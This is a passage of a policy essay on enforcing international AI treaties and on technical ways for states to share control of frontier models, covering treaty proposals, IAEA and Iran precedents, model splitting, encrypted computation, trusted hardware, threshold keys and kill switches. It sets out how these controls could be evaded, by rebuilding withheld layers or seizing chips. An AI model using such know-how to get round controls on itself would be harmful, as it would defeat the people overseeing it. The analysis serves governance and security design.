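The signatories argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, a few weeks after six American companies had signed a White House accord with no formal means of enforcement. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. He regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures and sees no existential threat in them. The proposal would make sense even if he is right, because containment standards exist to prevent engineering failures. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, objected that the EU's AI Act was already sufficient. The Act provides for penalties, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, but it applies only to those who do business in the EU.

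CNA also mentions that the Trump administration had just lifted a block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. The block had applied even though the institute is a government body with skilled testers and good relations with the laboratories. An international inspectorate with no rights of its own would be open to the same kind of block.

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron, the French president, followed up with a meeting of governments and companies. The resulting declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), names the Call for Control as one of its foundations and commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed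 it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down their systems when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

This is more than the Call for Control achieved, because some of the companies that build frontier AI have accepted duties of their own. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions in the French communiqué. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacked means of enforcement. A company that failed to shut down a dangerous model would have broken only a voluntary commitment.

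The UN has made little progress towards an institution. On 25 November a committee of the General Assembly approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), and the US and the EU objected. Russia had proposed the text, which CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) describes as opposing any monopoly of AI by a few companies and states. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December. CNews also reports that in September the American representative told the Security Council that the US rejected global governance of AI, while China's called for restrictions and close cooperation. Any plan that needs the Council to approve penalties would face that disagreement.

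### Certificates and trade bans

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for how countries regulate AI developers, audit each country's system and certify those that passed. It would not certify companies or models, which national regulators would continue to license and inspect. Member states would enforce the standards by banning imports from uncertified countries if AI had been used in the goods or anywhere in their supply chain. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. Certification could depend on taking part in both bans, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certification.

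The idea draws on existing bodies, including the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards for aviation and audits how well governments apply them. It can't ground an airline, but the American regulator assesses for itself whether a country meets those standards. Airlines from a country that fails can't open new routes to the US. The Financial Action Task Force works in a similar way against money laundering. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and governments and banks elsewhere raise costs for those countries.

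An agency like this would be hard to turn into a government. It would need auditors and a budget, but no data centres or models. Its only sanction would be to withhold a certificate, and the effect of that would depend entirely on how other states treated the certificate.

Trade penalties work best on countries that need trade more than their partners do, and the leading AI powers are not among them. If the agency withdrew America's certificate, every other member would have to stop importing American goods made with AI, which might soon include nearly all American goods. Few governments would do that over a regulatory failing. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods were made with AI. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so an army could train a model of any size without risking its country's certificate.

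MacAskill's plan also relies on trade. A country outside the project is "in good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above the project's compute limit without permission and has not launched cyber or other attacks on member countries. Such a country gets cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of its equity and profits, the right to trade in AI-related products, and a promise that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty. All of these benefits end if the country loses its good standing.

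The last item makes exclusion much harsher than an ordinary trade ban. Withdrawing a promise not to violate a state's sovereignty looks like a threat when the other side may be close to superintelligence. It might deter states from breaking the rules, or it might persuade a frightened state that it needs its own secret project.

In Trager's scheme, the agency has no models to sell or rivals to suppress. In Forethought's draft treaty, the project seeking the monopoly also controls every step of enforcing it, including overseeing the checks and changing the compute limit. The treaty's list of major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes, covers standing and enforcement but doesn't mention changes to the limit. Unless a change counted as an amendment to the treaty, the United States, with 52% of the equity, could presumably lower the limit alone and so ban training runs elsewhere that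 had been lawful.

The founding members together hold 67% of the equity, just over the two-thirds needed to declare a country in breach, so they could do this to any outside country even if everyone else voted against it. The other members cannot reach two-thirds without the United States, so the project could never enforce its agreements against its largest member. This effective veto weakens the plan where it most needs to be strong, since MacAskill designed the kill switches and split weights with an American seizure in mind.

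### Inspection by an agency, force by states

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a much tougher scheme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues. Under the agreement, the US and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit and perhaps a twentieth of what it took to train GPT-4. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a registered, monitored facility. The agreement would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made the rules harder to verify.

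A technical body set up by the coalition would carry out inspections, but member states would keep the power to use force. A member state with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence, or was about to, could take "protective actions" against a member or non-member, including cyber-sabotage and military strikes on data centres. These actions would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the state should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

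This avoids creating an agency with an army, and no single government could veto action. However, it lets each state judge the evidence for itself. If American intelligence mistook a Chinese weather-forecasting centre for a secret training site, the draft would give the United States a legal argument for bombing it. The low limits also require an intrusive inspectorate, because finding rooms that hold 17 advanced chips requires access to far more places than finding the giant data centres used for frontier training today. *A Narrow Path* would have a separate tribunal review the evidence before any penalty, which seems wise when there is time.

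Nuclear arms control is the main precedent for this division between inspectors and states. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and sign agreements that let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Inspectors compare the material with the state's records, install cameras and seals, and test samples for traces of undeclared work. If they find a problem, the director general reports it to the agency's Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board decides whether the state has broken its agreement. It can suspend the agency's technical help, and it can recommend that the General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, suspend the state's membership rights. For anything stronger, the Board has to report the case to the UN Security Council, which can authorise force or order sanctions that bind every UN member. The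 Council needs nine of its fifteen votes, and any of its five permanent members can veto.

| Arrangement | Sets the standard | Verifies | Judges a breach | Imposes the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | A possible new institution | Parties unspecified, with the institution's help | States, perhaps, once convened | Nobody named |
| Scientists' letter of October 2026 | An international body | Independent overseers | Nobody named | Nobody named |
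| Trager and colleagues | An international agency | The agency audits states, which inspect companies | The agency, through certificates | States, through trade bans |
| Intelsat for AGI, from Forethought | The project | The project | The project's voters, by two-thirds | The project's members, through trade exclusion |
| MIRI's draft agreement | The agreement | A technical body | In urgent cases, each state for itself | States, by sanctions and ultimately force |
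| Nuclear safeguards | A treaty and agreements with each state | IAEA inspectors | The IAEA's Board of 35 states | The Security Council |

### Iran and the penalty that no veto could block

Iran's case shows how slowly the nuclear arrangement can work. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites. Inspectors visited, and over the next year they established that Iran had hidden nuclear work for nearly two decades. The Board delayed a formal finding while Britain, France and Germany negotiated. In September 2005 it found Iran in non-compliance, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, and in February 2006 it voted to report Iran to the Security Council. The Council demanded in July that Iran stop enriching uranium and imposed its first sanctions in December.

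The first penalty came fifteen months after the Board's finding and more than four years after the opposition group's revelations. Russia and China used their position to soften the terms before voting for the sanctions. The UN imposed three more rounds by 2010. Meanwhile, Iran went from a test line of 164 centrifuges in early 2006 to around 19,000 centrifuges by 2013. It accepted strict limits only in 2015, after American and European measures against its oil and banks had done much more damage than the UN's.

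A similar timetable would be too slow for AI. Uranium enrichment was slow enough to leave time for diplomacy, but a developer could finish training a forbidden model, and copy it, well before the first penalty arrived. An AI agreement would therefore need its penalties ready beforehand.

The Iran deal of 2015 contained a penalty that a veto could not block. The governments that negotiated it wanted to lift the UN sanctions but feared that Russia or China would veto their return if Iran cheated. Security Council Resolution 2231 therefore reversed the usual procedure. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep it. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, the old sanctions came back automatically, which is why diplomats called the mechanism "snapback". Permanent members could still veto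 that resolution, but doing so would bring the sanctions back. The American plan of 1946 for controlling atomic energy had tried to abolish the veto on such penalties and failed.

The United States tried to use the mechanism in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. The attempt failed because nearly all the other Council members held that a state that had left could not invoke it. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in, invoked the mechanism on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the option expired. By then Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. On 19 September only four of the fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also failed with four votes in favour, and the sanctions returned that weekend.

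Russia and China could not prevent the sanctions from being restored, but they declared them void and refused to recognise them. Snapback can restore a legal duty to impose sanctions, but it can't make states carry it out. It also depended on the Council having agreed to each of the penalties years earlier. There are no earlier AI sanctions to restore, so states would have to agree on the penalties when they signed the treaty, before they knew who would face them.

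They might well agree at that stage, for the same reason. Suppose the nine founding members of Intelsat for AGI wrote into their treaty that chip exports to any member would stop 30 days after inspectors reported a serious breach, unless two-thirds of the votes favored continuing them. The United States would then need support from other members to escape the penalty, and could no longer protect itself by withholding its own votes. The exception would be if companies had bought so much non-voting equity that its 52% amounted to two-thirds of the votes. Certificates under Trager's scheme could work the same way. If they lapsed every year, a country would lose its privileges unless the agency renewed its certificate.

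Automatic penalties give more power to whoever can trigger them. Under Resolution 2231, one government's complaint was enough to trigger them, which is tolerable when the accused is a single state with a long record of concealment. In an AI treaty, a government could use the same right to disable a competitor for a few months at a decisive moment. Requiring inspectors to find a violation first would reduce that danger, but it would also give every government under suspicion a strong reason to bribe, threaten or replace the inspectors.

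### Should states keep the force?

To act as a check on the developer, an enforcement body must be able to stop it. But a body that could enter any data centre on Earth and shut it down against the host state's wishes would need the means to overpower that state. If it could overpower the United States, hardly anyone could restrain it. It could then seize the models it was supposed to police and become the world authority that the division of powers was meant to prevent.

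One answer is that states should enforce the rules and the agency should only inspect and report its findings. States already have armies, customs services and chip factories, so no new enforcement body is needed. An agency that only issues reports would have little means of seizing power, and states could check its reports against their own intelligence. The IAEA has gained staff, budget and access since 1957, but no one seriously fears that it will become a world government.

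The IAEA's record also shows that findings can achieve little once powerful states have decided what to do. In March 2003 its director general told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and the United States invaded within two weeks. In June 2025 the agency's Board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites nine days later, both without the Council's authority. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer track its most dangerous material.

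Inspectors' findings can also do harm. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. AI inspectors would learn where the largest clusters are, how well their owners guard them and which developer is ahead, all of which would be useful to a thief or a rival. Member states could reduce the risk by drawing inspectors from several countries and letting them report only whether a site complied with the rules. But such limited reports would make it harder for other governments to check the inspectors' conclusions.

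For policing outsiders, an agency that reports violations and leaves members to act on them is still better than an armed agency, provided that the members agree on the penalties in advance. This arrangement is much less convincing as a check on the project itself. The state with the most force would probably be the host with the most control over the project, and an inspector's report would not compel it to act against its own interests. The other members would also have to act while the model was still in training and the evidence still ambiguous, because their armies and trade bans would soon have little effect if the project achieved the decisive lead that MacAskill and Hadshar describe.

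The other members would therefore need to control something that the project needs and that they could withhold without the host's permission. They could stop exporting chips and lithography machines, but that would not affect chips already installed. Withholding part of the model itself, or a key that the hardware needs to run it, would take effect much faster.

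## Can states each hold part of a model that none can run alone?

Threatening to withhold part of a model is useful only if the other states need that part every time they run it. Under MacAskill's proposal, the nine founding members would have to combine their portions of the encrypted weights before anyone could use the model. After that, whoever controlled the data centre would have the whole model. A stricter arrangement, shared model governance, would require several parties to agree to every use of the model and every step of its training.

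In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed doing this without ever combining the portions. Their models were tiny by current standards, so their numbers are mostly of historical interest, but their method for measuring how well a split protects a model still applies.

### One input, two states

The units in a neural network form layers, and each layer does its calculations on the numbers that the previous one produced. Suppose Canada holds the weights of the first layer and Japan holds all the others, and they are training the model to recognise what is in a photograph. Each training step goes like this:

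1. Canada runs the photograph through its layer, which produces a list of numbers called activations.
2. Canada sends the activations to Japan.
3. Japan runs them through the remaining layers, compares the model's answer with the correct one, and works backwards to find how much each of its own weights contributed to the error.
4. Japan sends back gradients, which are numbers showing how the error would change if Canada's activations changed slightly.
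5. Canada uses the gradients to work out the corrections to its own weights.

Using the finished model takes only the forward half of this journey. A chatbot must repeat it for every token (a word or piece of a word), because each token it produces becomes part of the next input.

Either state can stop the process by not replying, without a vote or a court order. As long as Canada's layer stays on Canadian computers, a stronger neighbour can't simply take over the process. Neither state sees the other's weights. The same chain could run through nine states, but each step would have to wait for messages between them, which is one of the drawbacks of building across many countries.

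However, the veto is crude because Japan receives activations instead of the photograph, so it can't easily tell a harmless request from a dangerous one. If a government were using the model to plan a coup, its requests would reach Japan as lists of numbers, like any other request. The states would need another way to find out what their partners were doing with the model.

### What a missing part costs to rebuild

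A state that loses access to its partner's layers can replace them with random weights and retrain, instead of starting from scratch. Martic and colleagues call this model completion. They assume the attacker has everything except the missing weights, including all the training data. This is a sensible assumption for a joint project, whose members would probably share the data.

They define the hardness of completion as the fewest training steps in which an attacker could expect to retrain the model, divided by the number originally needed to reach the same level. A hardness of 0 means that the missing part takes no training to rebuild, and a hardness of 1 means that having the other parts saves no training. It can't go above 1, because an attacker can always ignore those parts and train a new model from scratch.

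An attacker might settle for less than the original performance, so the definition also covers partial recovery. Suppose an untrained model gets every answer wrong and the finished one gets 30% wrong. A model that has made 90% of that progress gets 37% wrong. Hardness at 90% compares the cost of retraining to that level with the original cost of reaching it.

Martic and colleagues trained two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also trained three agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. A3C and Rainbow played Atari video games, and IMPALA learned tasks in DeepMind Lab, a simulated 3D world. The researchers then reset one part of each model, usually a single layer, and tried retraining both the whole network and only the new part. With A3C they also tried a larger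 replacement part and other kinds of random starting weights, but neither helped.

In many settings, full recovery took about 40% as much training as the original run. Partial recovery often took much less. ResNet50 got back to 90% progress with 2% to 15% of the training it originally took to get that far, depending on which part was missing. AlexNet reached 80% progress with 8% to 22%, but still needed 50% to reach 90% progress. That is a higher percentage than AlexNet needed for full recovery. This is possible because full recovery is measured against the whole original run, which had reached 90% progress well before it finished.

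The number of missing weights made little difference to how much retraining was needed. AlexNet's smallest layer had about 35,000 weights and its largest nearly 17 million, yet replacing either typically took about 40% of the original training. In A3C, a layer's position mattered much more than its size. The first layer held less than 1% of the weights but took about two-thirds of the original training to replace, while the final layers took less than a third. So a small country could have as strong a veto as a large one without storing much of the model.

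The position of the missing part mattered less in ResNet50. Martic and colleagues suggest this is because skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, spread the network's work more evenly. Modern language models also have skip connections. If they behave like ResNet50, partial recovery could take little compute whichever part a state withholds.

The reinforcement-learning agents were harder to complete. An agent with a missing layer plays badly, so it has to discover good moves again. Rainbow needed about 70% of its original training to recover fully, but only 40% to 50% when the researchers gave it a record of games that the fully trained agent had played. Developers now use reinforcement learning on language models too, which might make missing parts harder to replace. But a member state that had used the joint model for a year would have a large record of the model's answers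 and could train on them.

All these figures are upper bounds. Martic and colleagues tried only a few methods and thought that much faster ones probably exist. An attacker might also have saved old activations or secretly added its own data to the original training. But the researchers never removed more than one layer or small block at a time. The figure for a state rebuilding a model from one-ninth of it would presumably be far above 40%, though these experiments don't establish how far.

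A coalition of states could come much closer to the experimental case. If nine states each hold a unique part, each has a veto, and a single hostile member can destroy the model by deleting its part. The states could apply MacAskill's six-of-nine rule to a split model only if they kept copies of one another's parts. The project would cut the model into 126 parts, one for each possible group of five states, and give each part to the four states outside that group. Any six states would then have every part between them, while any five would lack exactly one.

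In a large model, that one part might be a single layer. Five states that broke with the other four would face roughly the task that Martic and colleagues tested, at 40% of the original cost or less. Dividing an encryption key instead of the weights avoids this problem, because five shares reveal nothing about the sixth.

### Parts that stop fitting together

A thief might also collect the parts of a split model one at a time, copying Canada's in March and Japan's in June. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) propose a defence against this in *Unextractable Protocol Models*. They work at Pluralis Research, which wants people to pool their computers, train a model together and share the income from selling access to it. That business would fail if any participant could copy the whole model, so Pluralis has a commercial interest in showing that the method is secure.

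The method keeps changing the parts without changing what the whole model does. Suppose one part multiplies its input by 3 and the next multiplies by 5, so together they multiply by 15. If the participants double the first number and halve the second, they get 6 × 2.5, which is still 15. But a thief who copied the first part before the change and the second part after it would get 3 × 2.5, a model that multiplies by 7.5 instead of 15.

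In a real model, the weights are large tables of numbers, and a random transformation takes the place of doubling. One participant generates the transformation and builds it into the weights at the end of its part. Its neighbour builds the inverse into the weights at the start of the next part, so the two cancel out. Both then delete the transformation. They repeat the procedure regularly, for example every 30 seconds.

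Long and colleagues made 10,000 such changes to two language models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The models predicted text practically as well as before. At the lower numerical precision that developers often use, this required keeping a more precise copy of the weights on disk. With a change every 30 seconds, the larger model ran about 3% slower and needed 10% more memory. For versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, training took 1.6% longer. The team simulated everything on a single machine, so the results don't include the delays of a real network.

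To find out what a thief could do with mismatched parts, they joined layers taken from the 1-billion-weight model at different moments. The result was about as bad as an untrained model. Retraining it to a fixed standard of text prediction took at least 60% of the tokens needed to reach that standard from scratch. This is more than the 40% in the DeepMind experiments, even though the thief here has a copy of every layer, probably because every join between layers is broken, whereas the DeepMind team left most of the network intact.

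Another attack needs much less computation. If the thief can see the activations that the same input produced at both moments, ordinary algebra may reveal the missing transformation, and the parts will fit again after almost no retraining. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical and easy to prevent, but it looks more practical for a government. Spies who could copy another state's weights could probably copy its activations too, and a member state with normal access to the model could send it the same prompt on both occasions.

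The larger difficulty is that the method assumes many participants, each with only a tiny share of the computers. The system assigns computers to parts at random and keeps several copies of each part. An attacker succeeds if its computers handle every part within three successive changes. With 100 parts and three copies of each, Long and colleagues' formula gives someone who supplies 1% of the computers practically no chance. A state that supplied half, as the United States would under MacAskill's plan, would have about an 82% chance in any three successive changes.

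A project run by states would therefore have to decide permanently who holds what. But permanent members can secretly keep the transformations they are supposed to delete. If the United States held every second part of the model, it would be involved in every join, and it could use its records to fit together parts its spies had stolen at different times. The founders could limit this by giving each state one block of consecutive layers, so that it learned only the transformations at the edges of its block. The method would then mainly protect against outsiders, who would have to steal from all nine states at almost the same time.

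Splitting the model would also make it harder to examine. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can inspect or disable the weights of a model protected in this way, which could help someone run a harmful service without fear of a shutdown. In a project with only one copy of each part, any state could still shut the model down. But safety researchers who wanted to study the complete weights would have to ask all nine states to bring their parts together, and the model would be easiest to steal while the parts were in one place.

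### Hiding the weights during the calculation

Each part of a split model contains real weights, so an attacker can build on whatever parts it has. Secure multi-party computation removes this advantage by dividing every number into random-looking shares. If a weight is 7, Canada might hold 52 and Japan −45. Neither share reveals anything about the 7, so a state that tried to complete the model alone would have only random numbers to work from. To add two hidden numbers, each state adds its own shares, but to multiply them the states have to exchange messages. At the end they combine their shares of the answer to get the result.

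Homomorphic encryption allows one computer to do the whole calculation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The states could let an untrusted company run the model while they jointly control the key. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* that homomorphic encryption needs heavy computation even for simple tasks, while multi-party computation needs less computation but many more messages. They add that multi-party computation lets a group directly enforce its rules on the use of information, rather than rely only on legal penalties.

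In 2018 Martic and colleagues estimated that each multiplication takes more than 1,000 times the normal resources with homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times with multi-party computation. They concluded that neither method could be used to train large networks, so they turned to splitting the model.

Running a finished model this way has since become much faster. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) split the calculation between two servers, each with one modern graphics chip. LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, took 8.9 seconds to process a 64-token passage, and the slightly larger LLaMA-3.1-8B took 10.6 seconds. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system with three parties needed about five minutes per token for a model of the same size.

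But an unprotected model of this size would process the passage in a fraction of a second, and frontier models are many times larger. The system also uses up a new set of keys on every run. Processing one passage with the 7-billion-weight model consumed 134 gigabytes of keys, so a million passages would take 134 million gigabytes. Distance slows the system further. Ma and colleagues project that BERT-base, a small language model, would take 9.9 seconds over a network with a delay of only 4 milliseconds, compared with 1.1 seconds on their equipment. Messages between continents take far longer than 4 milliseconds.

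Ma and colleagues also tested BOLT, which combines homomorphic encryption with two-party computation. BOLT took five to six minutes to process 128 tokens with a BERT model, while their own system took one to three seconds on models of that family. They warn that the results aren't directly comparable, because BOLT ran on ordinary processors and relies on different security assumptions. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite reported times of hundreds of seconds per token for cryptographic methods. That figure looks too high for the fastest recent systems, but most of the cryptographic studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed tested models no larger than BERT.

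The faster system also requires a lot of trust. Ma and colleagues assume that both servers follow the rules and don't collude. They also assume a dealer who hands out the keys, and it is hard to think of one that nine governments would all accept. Their system normally hides the user's request, while the weights are public. A joint project would also need to hide the weights and guard against partners that broke the rules, and both would presumably slow the system further.

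None of these measurements covers training, which takes far more computation than answering a request. Even at the 24-fold overhead of 2018, a three-month training run would take six years.

### Trusting the chip instead

Trusted hardware is much faster. It keeps the weights and the calculation in a protected area of the chip that the machine's owner cannot read. To check what the chip is running, a state sends it a random number. The chip replies with that number and a digital fingerprint of its software, signed with the hardware's secret key. The signature shows that the approved software is running on a genuine chip, and the random number shows that the reply is new.

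According to Zhou and colleagues, this protection slowed most requests to language models by less than 7% in tests on Nvidia's Hopper chips, and hardly slowed large models at all. With so little slowdown, a frontier project could use it for everything. The project could also program the chips to run the model only after enough member states had approved.

The weakness is that everyone has to trust the manufacturer. Duddu and He assume that any statement signed with the manufacturer's key is true. Their threat model excludes side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes. Zhou and colleagues note that researchers have known of such attacks on trusted hardware for years.

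MacAskill's nine states would also face a political problem, because Nvidia, Intel and AMD, which make most of this hardware, are all American companies. A US government that had decided to seize the project could order them to sign false statements, and its laboratories could spend as long as they needed attacking the chips on American soil. Trusted hardware would therefore give the other eight states little protection from the United States, though it would protect the weights fairly well against dishonest staff, ordinary thieves and the smaller members.

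Combining it with splitting would help. If each state ran its own part of the model on its own territory, the United States couldn't get the Japanese part just by giving an order to a chipmaker, because someone would still have to break into a building in Japan.

| Method | Measured cost | What the states have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Model splitting, from Martic and colleagues | Little extra computation, but messages at every step | That a missing part is expensive to rebuild |
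| Changing the parts, from Long and colleagues | 3% slower to run and 1.6% slower to train, on small models | That participants delete the transformations and none has a large share |
| Multi-party computation, from Ma and colleagues | 8.9 seconds for 64 tokens, with 7 billion weights | Two servers that don't collude, and a dealer |
| Homomorphic encryption with two-party computation, as Ma and colleagues tested it | Five to six minutes for 128 tokens, on a BERT model | That both parties follow the protocol |
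| Trusted hardware, as Zhou and colleagues report | Less than 7% for most requests | The chipmaker, its key and the chip's resistance to attack |

### Would a cost of 40% or 60% deter a state?

Cost alone would probably not stop a state from rebuilding the missing part of a model. If the original training cost $500 million, a state could rebuild that part for $200 million to $300 million, roughly the price of three fighter jets. For the $1 trillion training run that MacAskill expects, 40% of the original cost would be too much for almost any government. But much of that money would pay for chips and data centres, which a host that seized the project would already have.

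A better measure is the time a state would need to rebuild the missing part. This can be estimated by multiplying the original training time by the hardness of completion and dividing by the state's share of the original computing power. If the project trained its model in three months, the United States, with half of the project's chips, would need about two and a half months at a hardness of 40% and about three and a half months at 60%. A member with 5% of the chips would need two years at 40% and three years at 60%.

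Splitting the model could well deter a small member from stealing it, and would be even more likely to deter a thief with no data centres. It is much weaker against the host, which might not need to recover the model fully. If a frontier model behaved like ResNet50, the United States could get back to 90% progress in between four days and four weeks. That partial recovery might not be enough, since the last few per cent of training could include the abilities that matter most. Nobody has tested this on a model near the frontier, and it would be reckless to build a treaty assuming a favourable result.

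The case for splitting is stronger if the other members can use the delay. Retraining on that scale would be hard to hide, so the other eight states could start rebuilding the American part right away, using the rest of the project's chips and the rest of the model. If both sides finished at about the same time, the United States would have given up a productive partnership without gaining a lead. That prospect is a deterrent, but it depends on the two sides having similar computing power. The United States could also requisition chips from its own AI companies, and the other states have far fewer chips to draw on.

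An honest member also achieves less by refusing to take part if its layers are cheap to rebuild. If the other eight can replace Japan's layers for 40% of the original cost, Japan's veto delays them by a month or two, and they may accept the delay. Making the layers harder to rebuild would strengthen Japan's veto, but it would also increase the damage if an earthquake destroyed the Japanese data centre.

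If a host had to retrain before it could use the model, the other states would gain a few months, which might still matter a lot during an intelligence explosion. But they would need a separate way to stop the host's chips during those months, because holding part of the model doesn't let them do that.

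## How would shared keys and shut-down switches work?

The nine founders of Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" would have two ways to restrain a host that seized the project: a shared key to the encrypted weights, and kill switches that can stop a data centre even if its operator objects. Shared keys are the more mature technology. Cryptographers have known how to divide a key since 1979, and the internet has relied on a key in shared custody since 2010. Nobody is known to have built a kill switch for AI chips that could withstand an attack by the government of the country where the chips are.

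### A secret that any two of three states can recover

A threshold key is divided into shares among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can use it together, but fewer than *k* cannot. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which relies on the fact that it takes two points to fix a straight line. With his method, fewer than *k* shares do not make the key easier to guess, as they would if each holder had some of its digits.

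Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three states should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line 7 + 3*x*. The secret is the line's value at *x* = 0, and each state gets the value at a different point. The arithmetic is done modulo 11, which works like a clock with hours numbered 0 to 10, so 11 counts as 0 and 13 counts as 2.

| State | *x* | 7 + 3*x* | Share, modulo 11 |
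|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Japan | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Germany | 3 | 16 | 5 |

The line goes from 10 at Canada's point to 2 at Japan's, a fall of 8, which on this clock is the same as a rise of 3. Going back one step from Canada's 10 therefore gives 7. Japan and Germany see a rise of 3, from 2 to 5, and going back two steps from Japan's 2 gives −4, which is also 7 on the clock. Canada and Germany see a rise of 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so they also get 7.

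On its own, Canada knows only that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1. A slope of 0 would make the secret 10, a slope of 1 would make it 9, and so on through all 11 possible secrets. Every slope was equally likely, so Canada has learned nothing about the secret, and no amount of computing power would help. This is a large advantage over splitting the weights themselves, where an attacker can build on the parts it already has.

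For a six-of-nine key, the computer replaces the line with a curve that depends on the secret and five random numbers. Six points determine the curve, while five leave every possible secret equally likely. A real key would be a much larger number, typically with more than 70 digits.

Shamir thought threshold schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who must cooperate. He warned that giving every member a veto could paralyse the group. With a suitable choice of *k* and *n*, a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block it. Blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1 members, so any four of the nine founders could keep the weights locked.

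The key can be stolen when it is first split into shares and whenever the holders combine them, because one computer then holds the whole key. If six founders combined their shares on a machine in an American data centre, the United States could save the key and use it later without the others' consent. The founders would need one of the methods cryptographers have since developed that let holders jointly create a key and decrypt with it, without the whole key ever existing in one place.

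### How the internet guards its root key

When someone types in a web address, the domain name system looks up the numerical address of the right computer. Digital signatures protect the answers from forgery, and computers verify the system's other keys using a single root key. An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, manages the root key and publishes its rules under the name IANA.

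The operator usually brings out the key four times a year, at a formal ceremony. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, the operator typically uses it to sign the working keys for three months, and the 58th ceremony took place in July 2025. Tamper-resistant devices at two American facilities hold the root key, and each facility has its own seven "crypto officers". IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven to activate a device. The officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with the operator, ICANN or Verisign, a company that helps to run the root of the system. The first fourteen, listed in IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010), included three Americans and came from twelve countries, among them Benin, Nepal, Russia and Uruguay.

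Seven other people hold shares of a key that unlocks the backups. This is a true threshold key, which any five of them can recover together. Each holder has to prove once a year that they still have their share.

ICANN records and livestreams the ceremonies, and independent auditors watch them. In *Signing the root in public* (2025), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, one key holder describes the job as part witness and part keyholder. He checks tamper-evident bags, seals and serial numbers, and carries a physical key to one of the inner boxes. Other people have the keys to the safes that contain the boxes.

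The officers' quorum provides much weaker protection than Shamir's mathematics. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* explains that an officer's key opens a safe deposit box on the operator's premises, and the smart card that activates the device is inside the box. The published policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card, so security depends on locks and witnesses. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) tells staff what to do if the officers cannot attend before the current signatures expire. They should reschedule if there is time. If there isn't, and they can't get the officers' keys, they should film themselves drilling the boxes open. If neither facility is accessible, they can create a temporary root key elsewhere and publish it.

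This makes sense for the internet, because expired signatures could make much of it unreachable. If an AI project copied the arrangement, the boxes would be in the host's territory, and the host could drill them open.

The US government had considered a design closer to what the nine founders would need. In *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, an option from 2008 or earlier, several organisations would each have held a share of the root key, and some number of them would have had to act together. No single operator would have had everything in one building. In an AI project, each state would keep its share at home, in equipment it controlled.

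The root key's quorum also became less strict in an emergency. No signature may last longer than 21 days, so the operator prepares a series of them at each ceremony. In April 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most travel, it revised its rules so that it could produce extra signatures further in advance and store them until needed. The officers still had to take part in the signing, but they would be consenting to a much longer period. If AI chips needed regular permission to run, a host would want a stockpile of signed permissions before anything else.

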